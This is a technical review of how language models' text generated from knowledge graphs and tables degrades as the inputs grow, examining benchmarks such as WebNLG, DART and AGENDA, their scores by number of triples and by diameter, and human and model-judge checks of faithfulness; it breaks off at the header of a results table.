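# How language model output quality falls as structured inputs grow in size and complexity, and what that implies for reliability

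## Structured inputs and how the text written from them is graded

Data-to-text generation is the task of turning structured data, such as a table, a database record or a network of facts, into prose. Typical products are match reports, weather forecasts and the replies of a dialogue system that looks up restaurants. Large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues, can now do the task from an instruction and a few worked examples. Their prose is usually fluent, but it can still omit or misstate facts, and on many benchmarks the scores fall as the input grows. Judging how reliable such a system is requires knowing what the scores measure and what counts as a large input.

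### Triples, graphs and diameter

The basic unit is the triple, a single fact written as subject, relation and object, for example (Alder House, architect, Ana Reis). A set of triples forms a knowledge graph. Its nodes are the entities and values used as subjects or objects, and each triple is an edge from subject to object, labeled with the relation. Graph-to-text generation is a strict form of data-to-text generation because the text must state every triple in the graph and nothing else.

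Two graphs with the same number of facts can differ a good deal. In the pair below, the building, its architect and its owner are invented.

| Star | Chain |
|---|---|
| (Alder House, architect, Ana Reis) | (Alder House, architect, Ana Reis) |
| (Alder House, city, Leeds) | (Ana Reis, birthplace, Porto) |
| (Alder House, height, 62 metres) | (Porto, country, Portugal) |
| (Alder House, year, 1974) | (Portugal, capital, Lisbon) |
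| (Alder House, owner, Northgate Estates) | (Lisbon, mayor, Carlos Moedas) |

Each graph has five triples and six nodes, but they differ in diameter, which is the longest of the shortest paths between any two nodes. If paths can follow edges in either direction, the star has a diameter of 2, because Alder House is one step from every other node and any two outer nodes are two steps apart (for example, Leeds to Alder House to Ana Reis). If paths must follow the direction of the edges, the star's diameter is 1, because the only paths are single steps from Alder House to the outer nodes. The chain has a diameter of 5 either way, from Alder House to Carlos Moedas.

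Published papers do not all count diameter the same way. Ribeiro, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ignored edge direction when they computed diameters in *Modeling Global and Local Node Contexts for Text Generation from Knowledge Graphs*. He, Yang and colleagues (2025) define diameter in the same words in *Evaluating and Improving Graph to Text Generation with Large Language Models*. But in their results on WebNLG, a collection of small graphs with matching texts, the group with diameter 0 has exactly as many graphs as the group with one triple. Their WebNLG diameters therefore seem to be one lower than those in the 2020 paper, so a star with diameter 2 in the 2020 paper would have diameter 1 in the 2025 paper.

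### From graph to text

A good text for the star would be:

> Ana Reis designed Alder House, which stands 62 metres tall in Leeds and dates from 1974. Northgate Estates owns it.

And for the chain:

> Alder House is the work of the architect Ana Reis, a native of Porto in Portugal. Portugal's capital is Lisbon, where Carlos Moedas is mayor.

Both texts took planning. The star's five facts can go in any of 120 orders, so the writer has to pick one, decide which facts share a clause, and make sure "it" still refers to the building at the end. The chain allows fewer sensible orders, because each fact only makes sense once the previous one has introduced its subject. But its topic changes at every step, so a pronoun soon becomes ambiguous and the writer has to repeat "Portugal".

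Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *The WebNLG Challenge*, call this work microplanning. It includes choosing words for each relation, merging facts that can share a phrase, choosing between a name and a pronoun, and dividing the text into sentences. One of their examples fits a date of birth, a birthplace and an occupation into a single sentence, which opens "John E Blaha, born in San Antonio on 1942-08-26" and ends with his job as a fighter pilot. His name appears once, and one "born" covers both the date and the place. They also note that the shape of the input affects grammar. Triples with a common subject tend to produce coordination ("was born in E and worked as a D"), while a chain more naturally produces relative clauses. The text need not start at the head of the chain. One text in their paper, about the building 103 Colmore Row, its architect, his birthplace Birmingham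 and the city's leader, begins with the leader and reaches the building near the end. Prose can follow a relation backwards, which is a reason to prefer the undirected count of diameter.

Linearisation converts a graph into the sequence of text that a language model reads. A common format puts each triple on its own line as "subject | relation | object", while another puts a marker before each of the three parts. The resulting text has no explicit links between triples. Ana Reis is the object of one triple and the subject of another, but only her repeated name connects them, and the triples may come in any order.

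The order of the input seems to have little effect on recent models' output. When He and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral the WebNLG graphs in random order, it scored 28.4 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human texts), against 28.6 with the original order. On a second dataset, random order scored about two points higher. The format of the input can have a larger effect. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, when told only to generate text from the graph, often treated the markers as names and wrote about "Entity H". A longer prompt that explained the markers removed the problem.

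Tables and records can be converted to triples fairly easily. For *DART*, Zhang, Radev and colleagues (2020) had annotators name a parent for each column of a Wikipedia table. In a table of sports teams, for instance, the parent of the stadium column is the team column. Each cell then becomes a triple with the parent's value as subject, the column's name as relation and the cell as object, such as (Amsterdam Admirals, stadium, Olympisch Stadion). A restaurant record is simpler to convert because the restaurant's name is the subject of every triple. JSON, the format in which many programs exchange data, can be converted in the same way. A flat JSON record forms a star, and nesting one record inside another adds depth. The conversion does involve judgement, because Zhang and colleagues point out that many tables allow several correct trees, and the choice of tree can change the diameter.

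### The datasets

Three collections of graphs with matching texts supply much of the evidence on input size.

| | WebNLG (2017) | DART | AGENDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph–text pairs | 25,298 | 82,191 | about 40,000 |
| Size of a graph | 1 to 7 triples | 1 to 10 triples | on average 12.4 entities, 4.4 relations |
| Average text | 23 words | 22 words | 141 words |
| Source of the graphs | DBpedia | tables, restaurant records, WebNLG | software that reads the abstract |

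WebNLG takes its facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) reports that paid online workers wrote a sentence for each single triple and, for larger graphs, merged such sentences into a natural text. Five other workers then judged each merged text on several questions, including whether it contained "all and only the information from the data". Texts that received three negative answers to any one question were removed, which cut 8.7% of the corpus. About half of the graphs in that early version were deeper than a star. The 2017 test set is weak on the largest graphs, since only 45 of its 1,862 graphs have six or seven triples, by the count of Priyanka and colleagues.

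DART is larger than WebNLG but less varied than it looks. Restaurant records supply 42,462 of its pairs and use only seven relations, and WebNLG itself supplies another 27,731. DART's open range of topics comes from Wikipedia tables, which account for about 15% of the pairs. A model that does equally well on WebNLG and DART has therefore passed two overlapping tests. Zhang and colleagues also excluded the few graphs with more than ten triples because the human-written texts for them were poor, so people evidently found large inputs hard too.

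The AGENDA dataset comes from *Text Generation from Knowledge Graphs with Graph Transformers* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Bekal and colleagues, 2019), which used software to extract technical terms and the relations between them from the abstracts of papers at 12 artificial intelligence conferences. The model gets a paper's title and the resulting graph, and has to write the abstract. The average graph has 12.4 entities but only 4.4 relations, so it splits into at least about eight unconnected pieces. Four or five relations cannot account for the 141 words of an average abstract, and the real abstract always contains a great deal that the graph lacks. A model that stated only what is in the graph would do badly on AGENDA, so results on AGENDA and WebNLG do not measure the same ability.

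### Errors and scores

Text written from a structured input can have three kinds of error, illustrated here with the star graph. An omission leaves out a fact, as when "Ana Reis designed Alder House, which stands 62 metres tall in Leeds and dates from 1974" does not name the owner. A contradiction states a fact wrongly, as in "Alder House owns Northgate Estates". A fabrication adds a claim that the input does not support, as in "Alder House is an office block in Leeds".

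A text is faithful if it neither alters nor adds to its input, even if it omits half of it. Faithfulness is judged against the input, so a true statement can still be a fabrication. If the chain text had called Porto "Portugal's second city", that would be correct, but no triple supports it. The boundaries between categories are not always sharp. Priyanka and colleagues counted it as an unsupported addition when a model wrote that a footballer "plays for" a team for which the graph gave only the relation "club". A wrong height can also count twice, once as a contradiction and once as an omission of the correct height.

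The oldest and cheapest way of grading compares the output with one or more reference texts by people. BLEU takes the runs of one, two, three and four words in the output, works out what share of each also occurs in a reference, and combines the four shares into one number, with a penalty for texts that are too short. The score chrF++ uses runs of characters as well as words, so a different ending on a word costs less, and it also asks how much of the reference turns up in the output. Both run from 0 to 100. Take the reference "Alder House stands 62 metres tall" and two outputs:

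> The height of Alder House is 62 metres.
> Alder House stands 26 metres tall.

The upper sentence is correct and shares four of its eight words with the reference, while the lower one gets the height wrong but shares five of its six. Extra references reduce this effect, and WebNLG has up to three per graph, but even very good texts score far below 100 BLEU. The six models that Priyanka and colleagues tested scored between 52 and 59 on the 2017 WebNLG test set. Newer scores such as BERTScore and BLEURT use a language model to compare meaning instead of wording, but they also depend on a reference.

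People can also grade the text directly. For WebNLG, Ribeiro and colleagues had four crowdworkers rate each text from 1 to 5 for fluency (whether it reads naturally) and adequacy (whether it clearly expresses the data). The human-written references averaged 4.24 for fluency and 4.63 for adequacy, so these scores, rather than 5, are the practical ceiling. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues had 15 computer science students pick the best and worst of two or three abstracts. The question about informativeness concerned the title and the use of suitable scientific terms, and the students were not asked whether the abstract agreed with the graph.

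A rating doesn't show which facts are wrong. Two annotators in a study by He and colleagues therefore counted the entities and relations in each text that were missing or had no basis in the graph, keeping separate counts for the two kinds of error. Unlike a rating from 1 to 5, these counts can be compared with the number of facts in the input, but they depend on how strict the annotators are. In a sample of 200 from WebNLG, even the human-written texts averaged 0.56 unsupported entities each. Either the annotators applied a very strict standard or the corpus contains more errors than its own checks suggest.

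The third way is to have another language model check the text. Priyanka and colleagues used two such judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, which were given the graph and the text but no reference. For faithfulness, each judge answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the graph supports every stated fact, whether all names and values are correct, and whether the text avoids reversing or contradicting any relation. For coverage, each judge checked each triple in turn to see whether the text described it. The coverage score is the share of triples described, and the remainder is the share omitted. Judges miss some kinds of errors and differ in strictness, so only scores from the same judge are comparable.

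### Four ways in which an input can grow

"Larger" and "more complex" can refer to at least four quantities. The simplest is the number of facts. A star-shaped graph with 50 triples requires ten times as many statements as one with five, though both have a diameter of 2.

An input's length is separate from its number of triples. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Replacing the name Northgate Estates with a paragraph of description would add many tokens, but the input would still have only five triples. The length of the human texts in WebNLG also does not rise steadily with the number of triples. In the early version that Gardent and colleagues describe, the texts averaged 23 tokens for two triples, 17 for three, 36 for four and 30 for five.

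Diameter can change while the number of facts and tokens stays about the same, as with the star and the chain, but in the benchmarks it seldom changes independently of size. A connected graph's diameter cannot exceed its number of triples, so a group of graphs with diameter 3 or more contains none with only one or two triples. Comparing graphs by diameter therefore partly compares them by size, unless the researcher holds size fixed.

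The last quantity is how much searching a model must do before it can use the facts. To put the chain into words, it only has to state five triples in a sensible order. To name the mayor of the capital of the country where the architect of Alder House was born, it has to follow five links, without having to choose between links. Now suppose that Ana Reis also has a residence and an employer, that each of these starts a chain as long as the one through Porto, and that the task is to find the path from Alder House to Carlos Moedas. The model now has three links to choose from at Ana Reis, and it can tell that Porto is the right one only by looking four steps ahead, to the mayor. This distance is the lookahead, and it can be longer in a small graph than in a very large one. WebNLG and DART hardly test it, since their task is to state every triple rather than to find a path.

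## Scores against reference texts, sorted by input size

A simple way to study input size is to run a model on a whole benchmark, group the test graphs by number of triples or by diameter, and compare the groups' average reference-overlap scores. This needs no new data, and several papers on graph-to-text generation include such a breakdown. On most datasets, scores fall as the graphs grow. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because large graphs also tend to have longer texts and may cover different subjects or have fewer counterparts in the training data.

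### Early results on meaning graphs and WebNLG

*Enhancing AMR-to-Text Generation with Dual Graph Representations* (Ribeiro, Gardent and Gurevych, 2019) studies text generation from Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which records a sentence's meaning as a graph of concepts and the relations between them. The model has to recover the sentence from the graph. These graphs are large by WebNLG standards. In the larger of the two datasets, they average 17 nodes, and their diameters average 6.7 and reach 20.

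The researchers trained four models on 36,521 of these graphs and scored them with METEOR, an overlap score that also gives credit for matching word stems and synonyms. Their best model overall used a graph neural network, which builds a numerical description of each node from those of its neighbours. Its METEOR scores fell whichever way they sorted the test set:

| Test graphs sorted by | Lowest group | Middle group | Highest group |
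|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter (up to 7, up to 13, 14–20) | 36.2 | 33.0 | 30.7 |
| Sentence length (up to 20, up to 50, up to 240 tokens) | 37.9 | 33.3 | 26.9 |
| Most edges leaving any one node (0–3, 4–8, 9–18) | 35.0 | 33.1 | 22.2 |

Scores fell least as graph diameter grew, by 5.5 points, compared with 11.0 for sentence length and 12.8 for the number of edges leaving one node. A node with nine or more outgoing edges resembles the center of a star, so low scores on these graphs were associated more with breadth than with depth.

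According to the paper, scores fall as diameter grows because larger graphs hold more information to encode and because the models had few large graphs to learn from. In the training set, 71% of graphs had a diameter of 7 or less and only 2%, or about 730, had a diameter above 13. If the test set has the same mix, the group with the largest diameters contains fewer than 30 graphs, so its average score is uncertain. The model in the table scored below two rivals in that group, although it beat them in both other groups.

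In their 2020 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues made the same kind of breakdown for WebNLG, using 971 test graphs on topics that also occur in the training data. Their new model, CGE-LW, combines information from a node's neighbours with information from the whole graph. They compared it with Melbourne and Adapt, two systems from the 2017 WebNLG competition. The scores are chrF++:

| Group | Graphs | Melbourne | Adapt | CGE-LW |
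|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 triples | 396 | 78.74 | 83.10 | 84.35 |
| 3–4 triples | 386 | 66.84 | 72.02 | 72.27 |
| 5–7 triples | 189 | 61.85 | 69.28 | 70.25 |
| Diameter 1 | 222 | 82.27 | 87.54 | 88.04 |
| Diameter 2 | 469 | 69.94 | 74.54 | 75.90 |
| Diameter 3 or more | 280 | 62.87 | 69.30 | 69.41 |
| 1 sentence | 388 | 77.19 | 81.66 | 82.03 |
| 2 sentences | 306 | 67.29 | 73.29 | 73.78 |
| 3 sentences | 151 | 66.30 | 72.46 | 73.21 |
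| 4 sentences | 66 | 66.73 | 71.26 | 75.16 |
| 5 or more sentences | 60 | 61.93 | 67.57 | 69.20 |

All three systems lose between 14 and 17 points from the smallest graphs to the largest. CGE-LW loses more when graphs are grouped by diameter, dropping 18.6 points between diameter 1 and diameter 3 or more, but much of the difference comes from where the group boundaries lie. A graph with diameter 1 normally has a single triple, while the smallest size group includes graphs with one or two. If all 222 graphs with diameter 1 have one triple, the averages imply a score of about 80 for the 174 graphs with two. CGE-LW's scores then fall from 88 at one triple to 80 at two, 72 at three or four, and 70 at five to seven. Nearly half of that drop comes with the second triple, and only about two points of it come after the fourth.

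Scores follow a similar pattern when sorted by number of sentences. CGE-LW's score drops 8 points from one sentence to two, then shows no clear trend up to four. *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation* (2020) also sorts scores by number of triples, on both familiar and unfamiliar topics, for T5-small, a small language model pretrained on general text. The paper describes larger graphs as obviously harder, and adds that the model seems to use the graph's structure more once there are more than two triples.

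### Datasets where larger graphs score higher

On AGENDA, the dataset of scientific abstracts, the 2020 models of Ribeiro and colleagues instead got higher chrF++ scores on graphs with more nodes and on graphs with larger diameters.

The paper attributes the reversal to text length. In WebNLG, larger graphs come with longer texts, which are harder to generate. AGENDA's texts are long whatever the size of the graph (82% of the abstracts have more than 100 words), so a larger graph gives the model more information for a text of about the same length.

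This explanation fits the poor match between AGENDA's graphs and texts. With a small graph, the model has to generate most of the abstract without guidance, and the result seldom matches the reference. Every extra entity is a term from the abstract, so copying it can raise the score. The node counts add to the effect because Ribeiro and colleagues made every token of an entity's name and of the paper's title a separate node, so some of the "larger" graphs may simply have longer titles. Scores were also low throughout, with CGE-LW reaching 18 BLEU on AGENDA against about 63 on WebNLG. The rise in scores is therefore poor evidence that models cope well with large inputs.

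*Graph-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Structure Pruning* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2022) reports another reversal on ENT-DESC, a dataset in which the model writes a short description of a main entity from facts about it and some related entities. Scores were best for graphs of 21 to 40 triples and rose with diameter. The mismatch between graph and text is the opposite of the one in AGENDA, since the average graph has 27.4 triples and the average text has only 31 words, too few to state more than a fraction of the graph. Li and colleagues found that graphs with larger diameters contain less noise, meaning input facts that the reference text does not use, and they attribute the rise to this. They also point out that diameter and size grow together.

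Scores on AGENDA and ENT-DESC depend on how well each graph matches its reference text, which changes with graph size. WebNLG largely avoids this problem because its annotators wrote each text to state the whole graph and nothing more. A fall in scores on WebNLG as graphs grow is therefore easier to interpret than a rise on the other two datasets.

### Mistral-7B on three test sets

He and colleagues applied the same design to a large language model that had no special training for the task. They gave Mistral-7B an instruction without worked examples and sorted its scores on DART and on the 2017 and 2020 editions of WebNLG. Each cell below gives BLEU, followed by chrF++:

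| Triples | DART | WebNLG 2017 | WebNLG 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.36 / 61.22 | 30.73 / 70.16 | 30.64 / 69.18 |
| 2 | 17.55 / 53.59 | 29.82 / 55.14 | 32.76 / 57.10 |
| 3 | 17.09 / 53.24 | 26.54 / 50.51 | 30.92 / 54.51 |
| 4 | 17.21 / 52.89 | 25.07 / 46.75 | 28.61 / 49.81 |
| 5 or more | 11.79 / 47.08 | 19.87 / 41.34 | 28.88 / 51.38 |

He and colleagues describe a consistent decline on all metrics, which holds for the 2017 WebNLG set. On DART, BLEU halves from one triple to five or more but hardly changes between two and four. On the 2020 set, BLEU is highest at two triples and falls by less than 2 points from the first row to the last, while chrF++ falls by 18. Omissions could explain this difference. A text that states three facts well and leaves out two would tend to lose more on chrF++, which, unlike BLEU, also counts how much of the reference appears in the output. The scores alone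 are not enough to confirm this.

The paper attributes the fall to planning, since more triples are harder for the model to put in a good order and combine. Two of its results on DART don't fit this explanation well. Half of the total drop in BLEU comes between one triple and two, although two triples have only two possible orders. BLEU then stays level from two triples to four, although the number of possible orders rises from 2 to 24.

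The other result comes from reordering the input. He and colleagues had a GPT model arrange the triples to follow the human-written text, which does part of Mistral's planning in advance. This raised BLEU by 0.3 points on the 2017 WebNLG set and 0.6 on DART. On the 2020 WebNLG set, it lowered BLEU by 1.8 and raised chrF++ by 2.1. The test is not conclusive, because the prompt did not tell Mistral to keep the given order, and planning also includes dividing the facts into sentences. Still, if choosing an order were the main difficulty, supplying a good one should have helped more.

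The experimental setup can also change the score as much as input size does. In three of the paper's experiments without worked examples, Mistral scored 16.60, 27.09 and 28.55 BLEU on the whole 2017 WebNLG set. That range of nearly 12 points is slightly wider than the 11-point difference between its scores on one-triple graphs and on the largest graphs.

### The dip at diameter 1

He and colleagues also sorted the results by diameter. Here are the BLEU scores, with the number of graphs in brackets:

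| Diameter | DART | WebNLG 2017 | WebNLG 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.29 (575) | 30.73 (454) | 30.77 (369) |
| 1 | 14.18 (3,463) | 27.92 (930) | 29.84 (1,042) |
| 2 | 18.60 (850) | 22.07 (337) | 30.60 (280) |
| 3 | 17.75 (201) | 16.66 (136) | 30.80 (88) |
| 4 | 20.57 (8) | 12.38 (5) | none |

The DART score is lowest at diameter 1 and higher at larger diameters, though the largest-diameter group has only eight graphs. The paper attributes the low score to fabrication, suggesting that a model given few triples may invent details to make the text coherent and satisfying to read. In one of its examples, Llama 2 7B received only the fact that Houston is the largest city in Texas and wrongly added that it is the state capital.

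However, this explanation of the dip relies on treating graphs with a small diameter as if they had few triples. On DART, graphs with only one triple have the highest BLEU. If fabrication on small inputs were lowering the scores, the effect should appear in those graphs first.

The group labeled "diameter 1" probably contains many large graphs, because the diameters in the paper by He and colleagues seem to be one lower than usual. On WebNLG, the diameter-0 and one-triple groups are the same size, and their scores are identical on the 2017 set and differ by about 0.1 on the 2020 set. The paper has 24% of graphs at diameter 0, 50% at 1 and 26% at 2 or more. Shifted up by one, these proportions are close to those in the 2020 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, which found 23% of its WebNLG graphs at diameter 1, 48% at 2 and 29% at 3 or more. He and colleagues may have counted steps between triples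 instead of between entities. Any star-shaped graph with more than one triple would then have diameter 1, even if it had ten.

This is an inference, and it is less secure for DART than for WebNLG, because DART has 848 one-triple graphs but only 575 graphs with diameter 0. The two groups have nearly the same scores, but the other 273 one-triple graphs must be somewhere else in the table, unless one of the counts is a misprint.

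Even so, the graphs at diameter 1 can't all be small. DART's test set has 1,762 graphs with five or more triples, but only 1,059 graphs with a diameter of 2 or more. If the diameter-0 group contains only single triples, at least 703 of the 3,463 graphs at diameter 1 have five or more triples. By the same reasoning, at least 1,572 have four or more. The real numbers are probably higher, because a graph with only three triples can have a diameter of 2 when counted this way.

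Size does not explain the whole dip. Graphs at diameter 2 scored 18.60, higher than any DART group with two or more triples in the breakdown by size. The source of the data is probably a second cause. The restaurant records, which make up about half of DART, are always stars, so all those with more than one triple have diameter 1. Graphs with larger diameters must come from WebNLG or Wikipedia tables.

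Texts from WebNLG seem much easier to match. Mistral scored 26.54 BLEU on three-triple graphs in WebNLG 2017 and 17.09 on those in DART. Priyanka and colleagues found a gap of about 10 points between the two datasets for all six of their models, including GPT-5 mini, which scored 51.9 on WebNLG 2017 and 41.8 on DART. Since DART includes material from WebNLG, its other parts presumably score lower still. DART's diameter-2 graphs therefore draw more on an easier source than its diameter-1 graphs do.

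The two WebNLG sets provide a further check because they have no restaurant records, and neither shows the dip. BLEU falls steadily with diameter on the 2017 set and stays within one point on the 2020 set. He et al. note this inconsistency and call for more research. If diameter itself affected BLEU, the effect should have appeared on both sets, since the model and the kind of graph were the same.

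### Six models from one to seven triples

*What Gets Unmasked First?* (Wang, Devasier and Li, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, with a separate BLEU score for each number of triples. The scores are for six models on the 2020 WebNLG test set. Four of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and LLaDA 8B, received only an instruction. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which can fill in the words of a text in any order instead of writing from left to right. The other two models are versions of LLaDA that were trained further (fine-tuned) on WebNLG. One of them, Graph-LLaDA, also has a component that encodes the graph's structure.

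| Triples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of graphs | 369 | 349 | 350 | 305 | 213 | 114 | 79 |
| LLaDA 8B | 62.41 | 55.21 | 44.23 | 36.12 | 32.53 | 37.80 | 40.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.97 | 49.90 | 46.34 | 42.37 | 41.48 | 38.29 | 40.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.05 | 55.18 | 50.67 | 46.77 | 44.96 | 41.64 | 43.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.38 | 58.76 | 54.71 | 50.37 | 47.34 | 43.55 | 43.42 |
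| LLaDA 8B, fine-tuned | 63.65 | 57.14 | 54.19 | 52.62 | 51.94 | 50.83 | 50.17 |
| Graph-LLaDA | 68.42 | 60.30 | 58.04 | 55.78 | 51.76 | 47.70 | 51.70 |

All six models have much lower BLEU scores on large graphs than on single triples. The decrease is consistent across models only up to five triples, although Wang and colleagues describe it as consistent without that limit. Four of the six models score higher at seven triples than at six, and LLaDA without fine-tuning gains 7.5 points between five and seven. This upturn may be chance, because the groups with six and seven triples are small and the researchers ran each model only once. Any apparent threshold at six or seven triples could also be chance.

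Llama 3.3 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and scores higher at every input size, but both lose about 21 points between their best group and their worst. Fine-tuning did more to reduce the decline on larger inputs. With the help of a correction to the order in which the model fills in words, it raised LLaDA's score by only 1.2 points at one triple but by 19.4 at five.

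Part of that gain may come from learning how WebNLG texts are structured. The common prompt asked for "a single natural-language sentence" regardless of graph size, but in the 2020 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, 60% of the WebNLG graphs were paired with texts of two or more sentences. A model that follows the prompt will often differ from the references in structure, especially on large graphs. A fine-tuned model has been trained on thousands of WebNLG texts and can learn to divide the facts into sentences as the annotators did.

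An example in the paper by Wang and colleagues shows that content changes too. The input has four triples about the company Hypermarcas: its industry, its locations in São Paulo and Brazil, and the area of Brazil. LLaDA without fine-tuning wrote one sentence and left out the area. The fine-tuned version did not follow the instruction and wrote three sentences, which included every fact but repeated the area. Some of the low BLEU on large graphs therefore reflects real omissions and some probably reflects the prompt, but the score doesn't separate the two.

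The results also differ sharply from those of He and colleagues on the same test set. Both papers have the same number of graphs at each size, yet Llama 3.1 8B falls from 59 BLEU at one triple to about 40 at five or more, while Mistral falls only from 31 to 29. The papers used different models, prompts and scoring procedures. Scoring alone can account for a few points. When Priyanka and colleagues retrained T5-large, an older model often used as a baseline, they got 47.87 BLEU on DART against a published 50.66, and they attribute such differences to the evaluation protocol. They do not break down their overlap scores by input size, so they don't show how scores change with size for the newest models in their comparison, such as Gemma 4.

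### Quantities that rise together

In these breakdowns, a graph with more triples usually also has a larger diameter and a longer reference text, and it may resemble fewer of the training examples. Any of these could lower the score, and the results can only partly separate their effects.

A shortage of large graphs in the training data cannot be the only cause. It plausibly explains the fall on AMR, where the models learned the task entirely from the dataset. But scores on WebNLG also fell steeply for the four models that Wang and colleagues tested without fine-tuning. Fine-tuned LLaDA, which did learn from the WebNLG training set, had the flattest curve of the six models.

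Text length is harder to rule out. On AMR, scores fell twice as far from short to long sentences as from small to large graph diameters, and on WebNLG, scores follow much the same pattern by number of sentences as by number of triples. On AGENDA, where text length hardly varies with the graph, scores don't fall, although the poor match between graphs and texts could also explain that. Separating the effect of length from that of size would require graphs with the same number of triples but reference texts of different lengths.

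The effect of diameter also needs to be tested with the number of triples held fixed, for example by comparing stars of five triples with chains of five triples from the same source. None of these papers reports such a comparison, so the evidence that depth itself lowers the score is weak. Even in the clearest case, the 2017 WebNLG set, deeper graphs are bound to have more triples.

There is a further problem that would remain even if all these quantities were under control. The more facts a text has to state, the more good versions of it there are. A writer can divide each of the 120 orders of five facts about one building into sentences in 16 ways, which makes 1,920 arrangements before any choice of words, against at most three references in WebNLG. With a single fact, a correct text has a fair chance of resembling one of them closely. With five it has much less, and BLEU is sensitive to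 this because it looks for runs of up to four words. Compare a reference with an output that states the same two facts:

> Ana Reis designed Alder House, which stands in Leeds.
> Alder House, which Ana Reis designed, stands in Leeds.

The sentences use the same nine words but, ignoring punctuation, share no four-word sequence. An input with one triple has no second fact to reorder. The effect of reordering should be strongest over the first few triples and then weaken, because the wording within each fact can still match no matter how many facts there are. The WebNLG scores of CGE-LW and most of the models above roughly follow this pattern.

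Priyanka and colleagues describe a GPT-5 mini output that conveys the same meaning as the reference texts but shares little wording with them. The input was a graph of four triples about binignit, a dish with sago and sweet potato. Across their 2017 WebNLG outputs, the overlap scores correlated well with one another (0.62 to 0.92) but only weakly with a model judge's ratings of faithfulness (0.06 to 0.36).

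A simple control would show how much of the fall comes from this freedom of wording. For each graph with several references, a researcher could score one human-written text against the others and plot the results by number of triples. If the human texts lost as many points as the models' outputs between one triple and seven, the fall would be weak evidence that the models' output gets worse. None of the papers discussed here reports this comparison. Without it, a falling BLEU or chrF++ curve shows that outputs and references diverge as inputs grow, but not how many of the added differences are mistakes.

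## Checks of the text against its input

A correct text can be worded in more ways as the number of facts grows, but even with only one fact, a different wording can lower an overlap score. In an example from Priyanka and colleagues, a triple names Austrian German as the language of Austria. GPT-5 mini wrote "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria", which is correct but shares little wording with any of the three references.

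Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, saw this across a whole test set. They gave ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) the 1,779 English graphs of WebNLG 2020 without worked examples. It scored 42.4 on BLEU, well below the 53.9 of the best system in that year's WebNLG competition. On METEOR, which is more tolerant of different wording, the scores were much closer, at 40.9 and 41.7. They concluded that ChatGPT expressed roughly the same content in different orders and word forms. Finding out whether larger graphs also bring more mistakes requires comparing the texts with the triples.

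### Ratings by people

Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers rate human-written texts alongside the output of two systems, which gives the kind of control that the overlap scores lack. They sampled 20 graphs of each size from one to seven triples. The systems were Adapt and CGE, a close relative of the CGE-LW model. These are the average adequacy ratings, from 1 to 5:

| Triples | Adapt | CGE | Human-written |
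|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4.59 | 4.72 | 4.69 |
| 3–4 | 4.45 | 4.50 | 4.66 |
| 5–7 | 4.35 | 4.45 | 4.59 |

Ratings of the human-written texts fell by 0.10 points from the smallest graphs to the largest. Either the human writers expressed large graphs a little less completely, or raters found it harder to confirm that every fact was there. Ratings fell by 0.27 points for CGE and 0.24 for Adapt, so subtracting the human decline leaves about 0.15 points for each system, or around 4% of the rating scale's range. CGE's ratings were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones on graphs of one or two triples but lower on graphs of five to seven, so the text itself does seem to get slightly worse as graphs grow.

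Fluency did not decline between the smallest and largest groups. CGE scored 4.18 in both, and Adapt rose from 3.94 to 4.08. Adequacy was lower for graphs with a diameter of 3 or more than for those with a diameter of 1 or 2 (4.43 against 4.61 for CGE, 4.60 against 4.66 for the human texts), though deeper graphs also have more triples.

Adequacy ratings are imprecise. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that grammar influences how people rate the semantic correctness of WebNLG texts, so a clumsy but complete text may lose points. For a more exact check, Axelsson and Skantze generated texts from 210 graphs of seven triples each and had three crowdworkers decide, for every triple, whether the text stated it, did not mention it or contradicted it. Agreement between the workers was 0.016 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is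 perfect, so Axelsson and Skantze discarded the answers and labeled the triples themselves. When they tried much larger graphs, the workers performed even worse as the number of triples grew beyond 5 to 10. Crowd ratings are therefore least dependable on large inputs, the ones that matter most here, and this may also explain part of the 0.10-point fall for human-written texts.

The researchers themselves labelled 1,409 of the 1,470 triples as correctly stated by ChatGPT, 23 as left out and 38 as misstated. They also found that 31 of the 210 texts (15%) contained information that was not in the graph, such as the recurring claim that a person "was survived by" a spouse, child or parent. All the graphs had seven triples, so these counts give an error rate for that size but don't show how the rate changes as graphs grow.

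### Six systems and two model judges

Model judges make it affordable to check every text in a test set. Priyanka and colleagues did this in October 2026 for six systems on the 1,862 test graphs of WebNLG 2017 and reported results for almost every graph size.

The researchers trained two of the systems on WebNLG. They fine-tuned all of T5-large, and adapted the newer T5-Gemma2 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The other four, Gemma-4-31B, Granite-4.2-30B, GPT-5 mini and Nemotron-3-Ultra, received a detailed prompt with three worked examples, chosen from the training set for their similarity to the test graph. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in these four models, except in GPT-5 mini, where they set it to the minimum.

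A text counts as a faithfulness failure if a judge answers "no" to any of the three questions about unsupported facts, names and values, and relations. Each cell below gives the percentage of texts with a faithfulness failure, followed by the percentage with at least one missing triple, both according to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Triples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of graphs | 454 | 349 | 386 | 363 | 265 | 45 |
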